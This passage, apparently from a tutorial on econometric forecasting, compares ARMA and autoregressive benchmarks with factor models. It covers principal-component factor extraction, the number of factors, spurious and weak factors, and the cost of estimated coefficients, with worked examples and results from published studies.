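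The choice matters with real data too. Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2010), in *Variable Selection, Estimation and Inference for Multi-period Forecasting Problems*, forecast the same 170 series with autoregressions and with models that added up to five factors. They measured every MSE relative to an autoregression with lags chosen by the AIC from ten years of data. With 20 years of data and a horizon of twelve months, the average relative MSE was 1.083 for the factor model with BIC selection, 1.085 for an autoregression with BIC selection and 0.952 for an autoregression with AIC selection. So on average the factor model roughly ties with the BIC autoregression and clearly loses to the AIC autoregression. It still beat the AIC autoregression for 59 percent of the series, and its heavy losses were on prices, wages and money.

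### Why the ARMA model is hard to fit

Although these figures favor an ARMA(1,1) benchmark, few studies use one, mainly because its two coefficients can be nearly impossible to estimate separately.

When φ equals θ, the two terms cancel, so a pair of 0.2 and 0.2 fits exactly as well as 0.8 and 0.8. When the two coefficients are close, the fit changes very little as they rise or fall together. The likelihood, which measures how probable the data are under each pair, then has a long, nearly flat ridge, and the search for its maximum may stop almost anywhere along it.

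A small factor share puts a series in this position. If the factor explains a tenth of the variance, a φ of 0.9 gives a θ of 0.83, and a φ of 0.5 gives a θ of 0.45. With 240 months of data, the usual large-sample formula gives the estimated φ a standard error of 0.10 in the first case and 0.89 in the second. Since φ has to lie between −1 and 1, a standard error of 0.89 means that the data barely narrow its range. This imprecision does little harm to the one-month forecast, because all the pairs on the ridge fit about equally well. It can do more harm at long horizons, since 28 percent of next month's predicted deviation remains after another twelve months if φ is 0.9, and practically none if φ is 0.5.

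A longer autoregression avoids the search. If θ is moderate, it can also approximate the ARMA(1,1)'s weights on past values, which shrink by a factor of θ each month. With the example's θ of 0.63, the first four lags carry 85 percent of the total weight, and an AR(4) has an MSE only 0.6 percent above the ARMA model's. Estimating its two extra coefficients adds perhaps another 1 percent with several hundred months of data. I expect most forecasters would accept this small loss of accuracy in exchange for 120 models that never fail to converge.

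The substitution works less well when θ is large and φ is even larger, which is common for prices and wages. Marcellino and colleagues fitted models with a moving-average term to eight such series for which a short autoregression did badly, and their estimates of θ ranged from 0.50 to 0.94. For clothing prices θ was about 0.93, so the weights on past inflation shrink by only 7 percent a month. The first four lags carry a quarter of the total weight, and the first twelve carry 58 percent. Such a series needs a long autoregression or an ARMA model, and the ARMA(1,1) has done well for inflation in recent comparisons.

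### Direct and iterated forecasts

For horizons beyond one month, the forecaster must also choose between iterated and direct forecasts. An iterated forecast applies the one-month model repeatedly, treating each prediction as data for the next. A direct forecast uses a separate regression for each horizon h, with the value h months ahead regressed on current and past values.

Direct forecasts lose less accuracy than iterated ones when the model is wrong. An AR(1) fitted to the example series has a coefficient of 0.45, so the iterated three-month forecast keeps 0.45³, or 9 percent, of today's deviation from the mean. The correlation over three months is 0.36, so a direct regression keeps 36 percent. The three-month MSE is 1.88 for the iterated AR(1), 1.73 for the direct regression and 1.63 for the ARMA model.

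If the one-month model is right, the iterated and direct methods estimate the same forecast, but the iterated method does so more precisely. Direct regressions at long horizons have little independent information, since 20 years of data contain only 20 non-overlapping twelve-month periods.

The number of lags can also differ between the methods. If next month's value depends only on last month's, a one-month model needs two lags, but a direct two-month forecast needs only the current value. *Toward optimal multistep forecasts in non-stationary autoregressions* (2009) gives a similar three-month example and concludes that forecasters have to choose the lag order and the method together.

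Much of the theoretical literature favored direct forecasts, on the grounds that short autoregressions are rarely correct. Marcellino and colleagues tested this on their 170 series, with data from 1959 to 2002 and forecasts starting in 1979 for most series. They forecast 3, 6, 12 and 24 months ahead, each time using only earlier data. The table shows the average twelve-month MSE relative to an iterated AR(4).

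| Lags | Iterated, prices, wages and money | Direct, prices, wages and money | Iterated, other series | Direct, other series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| 12 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| Chosen by BIC | 0.95 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Chosen by AIC | 0.83 | 0.80 | 1.01 | 1.05 |

For the 135 series other than prices, wages and money, iterated forecasts did better than direct forecasts under every lag rule. The gap grew with the horizon. At 24 months, the MSE of direct forecasts, averaged over all 170 series, was 5 to 10 percent higher than that of iterated forecasts with the same lag rule.

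For the 35 price, wage and money series, the number of lags mattered more than the method. Going from four lags to twelve reduced the iterated MSE by 20 percent, without using any other series. Choosing the number of lags by BIC lost most of that gain because of its heavier penalty on extra lags. A factor model with an MSE 15 percent below that of an iterated AR(4) on these series would still, on average, forecast worse than an iterated AR(12).

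Later work has qualified the preference for iterated forecasts. Pesaran and colleagues simulated a weakly predictable series and compared direct and iterated autoregressions at a 24-month horizon. The direct forecast's MSE was 21 percent higher than the iterated forecast's with 60 months of data, but less than 1 percent higher with 240 months. On the actual series, using 20-year windows and lags chosen by AIC, the two methods were about equally accurate at three and six months, and the iterated forecasts were more accurate at 12 and 24.

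McCracken and McGillicuddy (2017), in *An Empirical Investigation of Direct and Iterated Multistep Conditional Forecasts*, compared the methods on 2,000 pairs of FRED-MD series. Their forecasts took the future path of the second series as given, as when a central bank predicts inflation for an assumed path of interest rates. Over the 2006 study's period, iterated forecasts were again slightly better. When they added 2003 to 2016, or used only data from the calmer period that began in 1984, direct forecasts improved markedly and were clearly the better choice for prices and other nominal series. They found no evidence that the iterated models had become more misspecified, so the cause remains uncertain. The result may not apply to ordinary forecasts, which are made without knowing the future path of another series.

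Studies still differ on whether to use direct or iterated forecasts. *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?* (2020) describes direct forecasting as standard in machine learning, while *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) iterates its ARMA and other econometric benchmarks, citing the 2006 result. Factor forecasts are often direct, and making the autoregression direct to match them may weaken the benchmark at long horizons.

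### Stock and Watson's contest

Stock and Watson compared 49 univariate methods on 215 monthly US series, with data to the end of 1996. The methods included autoregressions, exponential smoothing (a weighted average of past values, with less weight on older ones) and small neural networks. The benchmark was an AR(4) in levels, and all forecasts were direct.

The no-change forecast did poorly, with a median relative MSE of 1.12 one month ahead and 1.21 twelve months ahead. Choosing the lags by an information criterion made little difference on average. It helped more to test first whether shocks to the series were permanent, and to difference the series unless the test rejected permanence. With that test and BIC lag selection, the median relative MSE was 1.00 at one month and 0.94 at twelve. Neural networks were slightly ahead at one month, but only after trimming, and fell behind at longer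 horizons. These networks were tiny by present standards, so this result is only of historical interest.

A simple average of all 49 forecasts beat every individual method at six and twelve months. Its mean relative MSE at twelve months was 0.87, and it used only each series' own past. For a forecaster limited to one method, Stock and Watson recommended an autoregression with the test for permanent shocks and automatic lag selection. The 49 methods did not include general ARMA models, so we can't tell from this comparison whether those would have done better.

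### Judging a published benchmark

A reader can check most of what matters from a study's description of its methods:

- For prices, wages and money, the benchmark should allow about twelve lags or include a moving-average term. An AR(1) or AR(4) is too weak.
- For other series, a short autoregression is usually enough, but an AR(1) can miss a slow decline in the autocorrelations.
- A random walk is a fair benchmark only if it allows for any trend in the series, and a study should report an autoregression beside it.
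- At twelve months or more, the study should try an iterated autoregression even if its factor forecasts are direct.
- Both models should have the same target, transformation, estimation window and trimming rule, and the study should choose lags only from data available at each forecast date.

If a study reports several univariate models, the reader can change the benchmark by dividing one relative MSE by another. Suppose that, for a single series, the factor model's MSE is 0.85 times that of an AR(1), and an AR(12)'s is 0.90 times that of the AR(1). The factor model's MSE relative to the AR(12) is then 0.85/0.90, or about 0.94, so its gain falls from 15 percent to about 6 percent.

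## Extracting the factors and forecasting every series from them

Each month the forecaster extracts a few factors from the whole panel and uses them in all 120 forecasting equations. A badly extracted factor can therefore spoil many forecasts, whereas a badly chosen ARMA model spoils only the forecast of the series it was fitted to.

### Principal components, step by step

The standard method is principal components. Stock and Watson set it up as a least-squares problem, in which the forecaster chooses the factor and the loadings together to minimize the sum of

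(x_it − λ_i f_t)²

over all series and months. If the loadings were known, regressing each month's data on them would give the factor. If the factor were known, regressing each series on it would give the loadings. With neither known, the solution comes from the covariance matrix of the series.

Take three series: the growth of industrial production, the change in the unemployment rate and the growth of share prices.

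1. Standardize each series to mean zero and variance one.
2. Form the covariance matrix, which for standardized series contains their correlations. Suppose production has a correlation of −0.6 with unemployment and 0.2 with share prices, and unemployment has a correlation of −0.2 with share prices.
3. Find the leading eigenvector. This is the set of weights, with squares adding up to one, that gives the weighted sum of the series the largest possible variance. Here the weights are 0.66 for production, −0.66 for unemployment and 0.37 for share prices. The variance of the weighted sum is the eigenvalue, 1.71. The three series have a total variance of 3, so this component accounts for 57 percent of it.
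4. Apply the weights to each month's data. If production is one standard deviation above its mean, the change in unemployment 0.5 below and share prices 0.4 below, the sum is 0.66 + 0.33 − 0.15, or 0.84. Dividing by the square root of the eigenvalue gives a factor with variance one, which in this month is 0.64.

Unemployment gets a negative weight without the forecaster having to specify the sign, and share prices get a smaller weight because they move less closely with the other two series. The second factor uses the eigenvector with the next largest eigenvalue and is uncorrelated with the first.

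The signs are arbitrary, since reversing the signs of the factor and all its loadings leaves the fit unchanged. With several factors, any set of the same number of linearly independent combinations of them fits equally well. This makes it risky to name a factor "real activity" or "inflation", but it doesn't affect forecasts, because a regression on the combinations gives the same predictions as one on the original factors.

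The next table extends the earlier averaging example to smaller panels, again with loadings of 0.4 and uncorrelated idiosyncratic components. The middle column gives the variance of the average idiosyncratic component, and the last column gives the squared correlation between the true factor and the first principal component.

| Number of series, N | Idiosyncratic variance left in the average | Squared correlation with the true factor |
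|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.168 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.084 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 0.042 | 0.79 |
| 40 | 0.021 | 0.88 |
| 80 | 0.011 | 0.94 |
| 120 | 0.007 | 0.96 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first 40 series. The figures in the table assume known weights, but estimating the weights from 480 months of data lowers the figures in the last column by less than one percentage point. Boivin and Ng (2006), in *Are more data always better for factor analysis?*, cite a result that forecasters can treat the estimated factors as the true ones when the square root of T is small relative to N. With 480 months and 120 series, the ratio is 0.18.

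### Missing values

Principal components need a complete table, and real panels have gaps. Some series start late, and others are not yet available for the latest month. The usual remedy is the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which McCracken and Ng use to extract factors from FRED-MD. It alternates between filling the gaps and estimating the factors:

1. Put the series' mean, which is zero after standardization, into every gap.
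2. Extract the factors and loadings from the completed table.
3. Replace each filled-in value with its estimated common component, λ_i f_t. If a series has a loading of 0.7 and the factor is −1.2 that month, the new value is −0.84.
4. Standardize again and repeat from the second step until the factors stop changing.

The procedure changes only the missing values. Once it has converged, each filled-in value equals the one the factors predict, so it adds no information about them. The factor estimate for that month therefore depends on the series that are available, and is noisier if there are few. The algorithm also doesn't use the time order of the data, so if half the panel is missing for the latest month, it doesn't use last month's factor to help estimate this month's, even though one predicts the other.

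### How many factors

Adding a factor always improves the fit to the panel, so the forecaster needs a rule for stopping. The most common one comes from Bai and Ng's *Determining the Number of Factors in Approximate Factor Models* (2002). Let V(k) be the average squared residual over all series and months with k factors. One version of their criterion picks the k that minimizes

ln V(k) + k × [(N + T)/(NT)] × ln(min(N, T)).

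The second term, the penalty, is 0.050 per factor with 120 series and 480 months, so another factor has to reduce the unexplained variance by about 4.9 percent. The penalty shrinks as N and T grow, but slowly enough that the criterion eventually selects the true number of factors in an approximate factor model.

A few correlated series can be enough to meet this threshold. If seven factors leave 55 percent of the variance unexplained, the eighth has to account for 2.7 percent of the total, or as much variance as 3.2 series have. Six price series with a correlation of 0.5 among themselves and none with the rest of the panel have a leading eigenvalue of 3.5, so the criterion would count their common movement as a factor. That would be right for describing the panel, but the factor is useless for forecasting payrolls, and each payroll equation that includes it has one more coefficient to estimate.

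The criterion measures how well the factors explain the panel in the same month. It does not account for the series being forecast, the horizon, or whether a factor persists long enough to predict anything. Forecasters can instead choose the number of factors by applying an information criterion to the forecasting equation itself. Dufour and Stevanović (2013) did this with the BIC on a US panel in *Factor-Augmented VARMA Models with Macroeconomic Applications*, and got three factors for one form of the equation and six for each of two others.

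In *Dynamic Factor model with infinite dimensional factor space*, Forni, Giovannelli and colleagues (2016) compared using a fixed number of factors with choosing the number by Bai and Ng's method. They used US data from 1960 to 1985 and re-estimated the models on a moving ten-year window. The table gives each MSE relative to that of a model with five factors, averaged over horizons of 6, 12 and 24 months.

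| Number of factors | Industrial production | Consumer prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.38 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 1.02 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.93 | 1.06 |
| 7 | 0.94 | 1.13 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 1.17 |
| Bai and Ng's criterion | 0.99 | 1.04 |

For production, two factors forecast as well as the number selected by the criterion. The best fixed number was six for production and five for prices, but it may differ in other periods. In the data from 1985 to 2014, forecasting production with five factors gave an average MSE about 9 percent lower than with six.

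Extracting too many factors does limited damage to the factor estimates. Stock and Watson prove that the true factors are still estimated consistently and that the surplus ones shrink toward zero. The forecasts can still suffer, because the forecasting regression can offset the shrinkage by giving a surplus factor a large coefficient, and so fit noise.

### Which series to include

Boivin and Ng show that adding series does not always improve the factor. Suppose a researcher accidentally includes every series twice. The panel now has 2N series, but the noise in the factor has the same variance as with N, because each copy repeats the noise of its original. Extra series can also make the factor worse. For a simple average, doubling the panel lowers precision if the noise variance of the new series is more than three times that of the old ones.

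Correlated noise can do more harm. With 40 series that each have a loading of 0.4 and independent noise, the first principal component has a squared correlation of 0.88 with the factor. Adding 80 series with the same loading, but with noise that has a pairwise correlation of 0.5, lowers this to 0.33, because the first component shifts toward what the 80 series have in common. Detailed price indexes might be correlated in this way.

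Most of the lost information is in the second component, and the first two components together explain 89 percent of the factor's variance. A forecaster can therefore compensate for an unbalanced panel by extracting more factors, though each one adds a coefficient to every equation. This is one reason a model that seems to have too many factors can forecast well.

Idiosyncratic components are often correlated across series in practice. Boivin and Ng used a panel of 147 US series, 115 of which had idiosyncratic components with correlations above 0.5 with others. They forecast eight series using factors from the full panel, then using factors from panels with some series dropped or down-weighted. Factors from as few as 40 pre-screened series often did as well as factors from all 147, or better. Weighting usually reduced forecast errors too. One simple method is to divide each series by the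 standard deviation of its estimated idiosyncratic component before extracting the factors, so that noisy series count for less.

Boivin and Ng also describe a problem unrelated to noise, in which a factor that dominates a small panel may rank low in a larger one. If a forecaster adds 60 employment series to a balanced panel, the factors that matter for prices fall in the ranking, and a forecast that uses only the first three factors may leave them out.

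This suggests choosing the panel to suit the target. In *Forecasting economic time series using targeted predictors* (2008), Bai and Ng first screen the candidate series for how well they predict the target. One version regresses the target on its own lags and one candidate at a time, and keeps the candidates whose t-statistics exceed a threshold. Another uses penalized regressions such as the lasso, which include all the candidates at once and are less likely to select several near-copies of the same series. Bai and Ng then extract the factors from the selected series only. They found that these factors improved on those from the full panel at every horizon.

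Targeting loses the convenience of using one set of factors for all series. With 120 targets and four horizons, it requires 480 separate selections, and the forecaster must repeat each one at every forecast date using only the data available then. Otherwise, the selection would use the outcomes being forecast.

### Three ways from factors to forecasts

The first method is the factor-augmented autoregression, usually in its direct form. For each series and each horizon h, the forecaster estimates by least squares

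x_{i,t+h} = a + b_1 f_t + … + b_m f_{t−m+1} + c_1 x_it + … + c_p x_{i,t−p+1} + error,

with separate coefficients for each factor if there are several. This makes no assumption about how the factors evolve. Whatever the true dynamics, the regression estimates the best linear forecast from the variables it includes. The cost is a new set of coefficients for each horizon.

The second method forecasts the common and idiosyncratic components separately. With f_t now standing for all r factors, a vector autoregression describes their movement,

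f_t = Φf_{t−1} + η_t,

and a small autoregression describes each e_it. The forecast adds the two parts:

x_{i,t+h|t} = λ_i f_{t+h|t} + e_{i,t+h|t},

where the bar means "as predicted in month t". One model of the factors serves all 120 series and every horizon. If that model is wrong, all the forecasts inherit the error, and iterating it can magnify the error at long horizons.

When the model is right, both methods give the same forecast. Suppose there is one factor with a persistence of 0.9, the idiosyncratic component has a persistence of 0.3, and the common and idiosyncratic components both currently equal 1, so the series equals 2. Three months ahead, the second method predicts 0.9³ + 0.3³ = 0.756. The direct regression would have a coefficient of 0.3³ on the series and 0.9³ − 0.3³ on the common component, so it would predict 2 × 0.3³ + (0.9³ − 0.3³), which is also 0.756. The methods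 differ in how many coefficients they estimate from the data and how much they depend on the assumed dynamics.

Since principal components of a panel generally follow a VARMA rather than a finite vector autoregression, Dufour and Stevanović add a moving-average term to the factor equation:

f_t = Φf_{t−1} + η_t − Θη_{t−1}.

The forecast of the factors for next month is Φf_t − Θη_t, and the forecast for each later month is the previous month's forecast multiplied by Φ. As in the univariate ARMA model, the moving-average term can replace many lags. But the same VARMA model can be written in several equivalent ways with different coefficients, so the forecaster must impose restrictions to pick one. One option is to require all the factors to have the same moving-average coefficients.

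The third method, the state-space model, has the same equations as the second but uses the dynamics to estimate the factors as well as to forecast them. The tool for this is the Kalman filter, which computes, month by month, the combination of forecast and new data described earlier. With one factor and series that all have a loading of one and equally noisy idiosyncratic components, it first predicts the factor from last month's estimate,

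f_{t|t−1} = φf_{t−1|t−1},

and then corrects the prediction with the average of the new data:

f_{t|t} = f_{t|t−1} + K(x̄_t − f_{t|t−1}).

The gain K lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the quality of the new data. If φ is 0.9 and the factor explains half the variance of each series, K is 0.55 with four series, so almost half of the filter's estimate comes from the past. With 120 series K is 0.96, and the estimate is nearly the same as a plain average of this month's data. If the factor explains only a tenth of the variance of each of the 120 series, K is 0.76 after the filter scales each series by its loading.

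The Kalman filter therefore helps most when the panel is small or noisy. It also helps at the end of the sample. If only 30 series are available for the latest month, K falls and the filter gives more weight to its prediction, whereas the EM algorithm with principal components would use only those 30.

The state-space model requires the most assumptions, because the forecaster has to specify the dynamics of the factors and of every idiosyncratic component, usually with normally distributed shocks. Estimating everything by maximum likelihood is also slow with a large panel. Dufour and Stevanović (2009) describe two shortcuts that start from principal components. One then runs the Kalman filter once, and the other alternates between filtering and re-estimating the coefficients until they converge. They cite simulations by Doz, Giannone and Reichlin in which principal components alone and both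 shortcuts estimated the true factors about equally accurately.

### Which forecasting equation works best

Boivin and Ng (2005) compared three forecasting equations. The first regresses a series on the factors and its own lags, the second forecasts the series' two components separately, and the third forecasts the common component without specifying a model for it. They tried each equation with ordinary principal components and with a dynamic version that also uses correlations between months. The regression with ordinary principal components generally did best, in both US data and simulations. Dufour and Stevanović attribute the differences mainly to the equation rather than the estimator.

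This favors the method with the fewest assumptions, but Dufour and Stevanović's own results support it less at horizons beyond one month. They used 128 monthly US series from 1959 to 2008 and forecast from 1988 onward. The table shows each MSE relative to that of a direct autoregression with one or two lags. The VARMA column is for the version in which the factors share their moving-average coefficients.

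| Series | Months ahead | Factor-augmented autoregression | VAR for the factors | VARMA for the factors | Univariate ARMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 1 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| | 6 | 1.02 | 1.35 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| | 12 | 1.04 | 1.37 | 1.01 | 0.97 |
| Employment | 1 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 1.05 |
| | 6 | 1.09 | 1.16 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| | 12 | 1.07 | 1.17 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
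| Consumer prices | 1 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 1.01 |
| | 6 | 1.13 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.04 |
| | 12 | 1.13 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1.03 |

One month ahead, every factor method beats both univariate models. At six months, the factor-augmented autoregression is worse than the plain autoregression for all three series, and only the VARMA factors keep a small advantage. At twelve months, the univariate ARMA model is the most accurate of the five methods for production and employment.

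The moving-average term helps most for industrial production at six months, where the MSE is 32 percent lower than with a vector autoregression for the factors. But that vector autoregression forecasts much worse than a univariate autoregression, so the comparison exaggerates how good the VARMA forecasts are. Their MSE is 7 percent lower than that of the univariate ARMA model.

It is also unclear why the moving-average term helps so much. Increasing the number of lags in the vector autoregression to as many as twelve made little difference. In the 2009 paper's simulations, the advantage of VARMA factors was large with 50 months of data, but with 600 months their MSE was within about 3 percent of the vector autoregression's. The US sample is much closer to 600 months than to 50, so something about the actual factors, or about the years after 1988, must account for the rest of the improvement.

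The choice among the VARMA versions also matters. Dufour and Stevanović tried four, and at the 48-month horizon one had an MSE for industrial production 5.5 times that of the autoregression. A forecaster in 1988 could not have known which version to avoid.

The 2009 paper repeats the exercise with 332 Canadian series from 1981 to 2008, forecasting from 1998. For consumer prices, the same VARMA version had a relative MSE of 0.86 at one month, 0.84 at six and 0.91 at twelve, compared with 0.91, 0.89 and 0.98 for the vector autoregression. For employment, the VARMA version had 0.96, 0.93 and 0.99, so little of its gain over the benchmark remained at twelve months. The factor-augmented autoregression did very badly for employment at long horizons, with a relative MSE of 1.96 at 24 months. The first direct regressions at that horizon had to estimate coefficients on several factors and lags from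 at most 17 years of data, or about eight non-overlapping two-year periods.

### Static and dynamic factor methods

Econometricians call ordinary principal components a static method because it uses only correlations between series in the same month. It can handle delayed responses to a shock only by treating the shock and its lags as separate factors. Dynamic methods also use correlations between one series and the values of another some months earlier or later. They summarize these correlations by frequency, which separates slow common cycles from fast ones.

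Forni and colleagues compare two dynamic methods with the static one. The first, a two-step method, uses the correlations across months to estimate how much of each series' variance is common and how much is idiosyncratic. It then gives more weight to series with a large common part. It still assumes a fixed number of static factors.

The second method, which I will call the general one, drops this assumption. Suppose one shock u_t drives every series, but its effect fades at a different rate in each:

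x_it = d_i x_{i,t−1} + c_i u_t, plus an idiosyncratic component.

If the effect fades by a fifth each month in one series and by four-fifths in another, the two need different weighted sums of past shocks. If d_i differs for every series, no fixed number of static factors can represent the panel, even though only one shock drives it. The general method handles this by fitting small vector autoregressions to blocks of common components and recovering the shocks from them. The result depends on which series share a block, so Forni and colleagues average over 100 random groupings. With a single grouping, the worst of ten random draws had an MSE 35 percent above the best for industrial production and 49 percent above it for consumer prices. Averaging over 100 groupings cut these gaps to 3 and 5 percent.

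Earlier comparisons of the static and two-step methods disagreed. Boivin and Ng found the static method better in US data, D'Agostino and Giannone found the two about equal, and studies of German and Dutch output favored the two-step method. Forni and colleagues used 115 US series and ten-year estimation windows, and chose most settings using data from before 1985. The table below gives the MSE relative to an autoregression with up to 13 lags, averaged over 6, 12 and 24 months. For industrial production, the pre-1985 data favored six static factors, but the static figures in the table use five, which did better after 1985. With six, they would be 1.19 and 1.02.

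| Series and period | Static | Two-step | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production, 1985 to 2007 | 1.10 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Industrial production, 1985 to 2014 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Consumer prices, 1985 to 2007 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Consumer prices, 1985 to 2014 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 0.99 |

Before the financial crisis, the general method forecast both series best. When the crisis and the recovery are included, it falls behind the two-step method and the five-factor static method for industrial production, and loses nearly all of its advantage over the autoregression for prices. Over the full period, only one of the 18 comparisons with the autoregression shows a statistically significant gain.

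Forni and colleagues attribute the reversal to an abrupt change in the correlations among the series at the start of the crisis. Stock and Watson's proof that principal components are consistent holds when the loadings drift slightly and mostly independently across series, but it does not cover large simultaneous shifts. A method that estimates more features of the panel from ten years of data probably has more to re-estimate after such a shift.

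For the rest of the panel, Forni and colleagues first excluded 23 series for which the autoregression was at least 10 percent better than all three factor methods at some horizon. Among the other 92, the median MSE relative to the autoregression at twelve months was 0.98 for the general method, 1.02 for the two-step method and 1.07 for the static method. Although the exclusion favored the factor methods, the static method was still less accurate than the autoregression for more than half of the remaining series.

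That result is weaker evidence about static factors than it seems. The static forecasts used five factors and no lags of the series itself, because own lags had not helped forecast production and prices before 1985. For a series with a persistent idiosyncratic component, this leaves out the information that the autoregression uses. The two dynamic methods also forecast only the common component, so comparing the three factor methods with one another is fairer than comparing them with the autoregression.

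### Spurious factors

Principal components always produce factors, even from series that have nothing in common. *Spurious Factor Analysis* (Onatski and Wang, 2021) shows that in a large panel of unrelated random walks, the first three components explain about 61, 15 and 7 percent of the variance. A researcher would see three strong factors, although the series share none.

This happens because a random walk wanders slowly. Over any finite sample, most of its variation looks like a trend or a long swing, and a few smooth curves can approximate the long swings of almost any collection of series. The estimated factors are close to cosine waves whose shape depends only on the length of the sample. Standard checks don't reveal the problem. Information criteria like Bai and Ng's confirm the factors, and tests often suggest that the residuals are stationary, as if the factors had captured all the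 permanent movements.

Onatski and Wang recommend repeating the analysis in differences. With 120 independent random walks and 480 months, the first component of the differenced data explains only about 2 percent of the variance, which is what pure noise produces. A genuine common factor would normally still appear after differencing, though it might explain a smaller share of the variance. Plotting the factors also helps. If one completes half a cycle over the whole sample and the next completes a full cycle, they may be spurious.

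The problem can arise even in panels that look properly prepared. According to the list in their 2009 paper, Dufour and Stevanović left 14 interest rates and bond yields in their US panel in levels, along with hourly earnings in construction and manufacturing, which rose severalfold over the period. Some of their factors may therefore be partly trends. This might also explain why forecasts that iterate a model of those factors were so sensitive to the model's form, although Dufour and Stevanović did not test this explanation.

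### Weak factors

A real factor can also be too weak to find. Principal component analysis ranks factors by how much of the panel's total variance they explain, so a factor that affects only a few series ranks low even if it affects those series strongly.

Suppose a factor has a loading of 0.4 on m of the 120 series and zero on the others. Its eigenvalue is 0.84 + 0.16m, which is about 20 if the factor affects every series but only 1.64 if it affects five. With 480 months of data, sampling error raises the 1.64 to about 2.28, but pure noise in a panel of this size produces eigenvalues up to about 2.25. The five-series factor is therefore almost impossible to distinguish from noise, and the component that should represent it is mostly a random mixture of other series.

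Adding series that a weak factor does not affect makes the estimate of that factor worse, because they add noise without adding information. Adding months of data improves the estimate, but only slowly. Common signs of weak factors are eigenvalues that decline gradually with no clear gap, loadings concentrated in one group of series, and estimated factors that change markedly when the forecaster drops a few series or adds a few years. There are also formal tests for weak factors.

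A forecaster who suspects such a factor has the best chance of finding it in a smaller panel. A factor in energy prices that affects eight series is weak in a panel of 120 series but strong in a panel of 20 price indexes, and it is needed only in the price equations. If the group is very small, it may be simpler to add one of its series to the equation directly. With five series and loadings of 0.4, even the best average has a squared correlation of only 0.49 with the factor, so extracting it would help little.

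## Weighing in-sample R-squared against the number of parameters

A forecaster who has extracted four factors still has to decide how many to use in each equation. Using more factors improves the fit to past data, and the right number depends on how much of that improvement carries over to new data.

### Two kinds of R-squared

A factor's usual R-squared is the share of a series' variance that it explains in the same month. Forecasters instead need the partial R-squared, which is the share of the univariate forecast's MSE that adding the factor removes. With known coefficients, it equals one minus the relative MSE.

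In the earlier example with a factor persistence of 0.9, the first share is 50 percent and the second is 17 percent.

Stock and Watson's 2002 study shows the difference in US data. For each factor, the table gives the share of the panel's total variance that it explains and the relative MSE of twelve-month forecasts that use that factor, all earlier factors and the series' own lags.

| Factor | Share of panel variance | Relative MSE with factors up to this one, industrial production | Relative MSE with factors up to this one, consumer prices |
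|---|---|---|---|
| First | 13.7% | 1.06 | 0.64 |
| Second | 8.5% | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Third | 4.8% | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Fourth | 4.0% | 0.54 | 0.74 |

The first factor explains the most variance, yet on its own it makes the production forecasts slightly worse than an autoregression's. It mostly tracks output and employment, so production's own lags probably contain much of the same information. The second factor tracks interest rate spreads, unemployment rates and capacity utilization, and adding it cuts the relative MSE to 0.63. For consumer prices, the first factor provides the whole gain, and the other three make the forecasts worse.

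The 0.63 has a standard error of 0.25, so the reduction is only about one and a half standard errors. The shares also match the forecasts only approximately, because the shares are for factors from the 149 series with complete data, while the forecasts use factors from all 215.

*Forecasting with factor-augmented regression* (Cheng and Hansen, 2015) and *Revisiting Asymptotic Theory for Principal Component Estimators of Approximate Factor Models* (2023) both warn that principal components may not be ordered by how well they forecast a particular series.

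### Counting the parameters

This example uses 120 standardized series and four factors. An ARMA(1,1) model for one series has an autoregressive coefficient, a moving-average coefficient and a shock variance, so the 120 models have 360 parameters in total.

A factor model with an AR(1) for each idiosyncratic component has 480 loadings, 16 coefficients that link this month's four factors to last month's, 120 idiosyncratic autoregressive coefficients and 120 idiosyncratic shock variances. Six of these 736 parameters are redundant because rotating the four factors doesn't change the fit, so the model has 730 free parameters.

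An unrestricted vector autoregression with one lag has 21,660 parameters, made up of the 14,400 coefficients counted earlier, 120 shock variances and 7,140 shock covariances.

| Model | Total parameters | Slope coefficients in one forecasting equation |
|---|---|---|
| 120 ARMA(1,1) models | 360 | 2 |
| Factor model, four factors | 730 | 5 |
| Vector autoregression, one lag | 21,660 | 120 |

The last column matters more for forecasting. The total grows with the number of series, but so does the amount of data. The forecaster has 240 months of data to estimate the five slopes in the payroll equation, whether predicting one series or a thousand. Separate direct regressions for four horizons would require 2,400 slopes across the 120 series, but that would not make the payroll forecast any worse.

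The 480 loadings affect the payroll forecast only through the estimated factors. Each factor is a weighted average of 120 series, so errors in the individual weights largely cancel. The parameter count also depends partly on convention, because principal components also estimates the factors' monthly values, and counting those adds another 960 parameters for four factors over 240 months.

### What each coefficient costs

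Suppose next month's value of a series depends on one factor with variance one,

y_{t+1} = βf_t + ε_{t+1},

where ε has variance σ². A forecaster who knows β has an MSE of σ². A forecaster who estimates β by least squares from T months misses it by an error whose variance is about σ²/T. The forecast is then off by this error times the factor, and since the factor has variance one, this adds σ²/T to the MSE.

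With k regressors, the forecaster can rewrite them as k uncorrelated combinations, each with variance one, without changing the forecast. Each combination adds σ²/T, so

MSE ≈ σ²(1 + k/T).

Estimating k coefficients from T months of data raises the one-month MSE by a fraction of about k/T, whether or not the factors are useful. With four factors, the increase is 1.7 percent for 240 months of data and 6.7 percent for 60 months.

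The k/T rule understates how much estimation error raises the MSE when k is large. *Double Descent and Benign Overfitting in Macroeconomic Forecasting* (Carriero, Huber and Pettenuzzo, 2026) gives the exact fraction for normally distributed regressors and independent observations, which is k/(T − k − 1). The two fractions are nearly equal for four coefficients. For one equation of the vector autoregression, with 120 coefficients and 240 months, k/T is 50 percent but the exact figure is 101 percent, so estimation error alone doubles the MSE.

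### When four factors pay for themselves

Let g be the fraction by which the factors would lower the MSE if the forecaster knew their coefficients. With estimated coefficients, the relative MSE is about

(1 − g)(1 + k/T).

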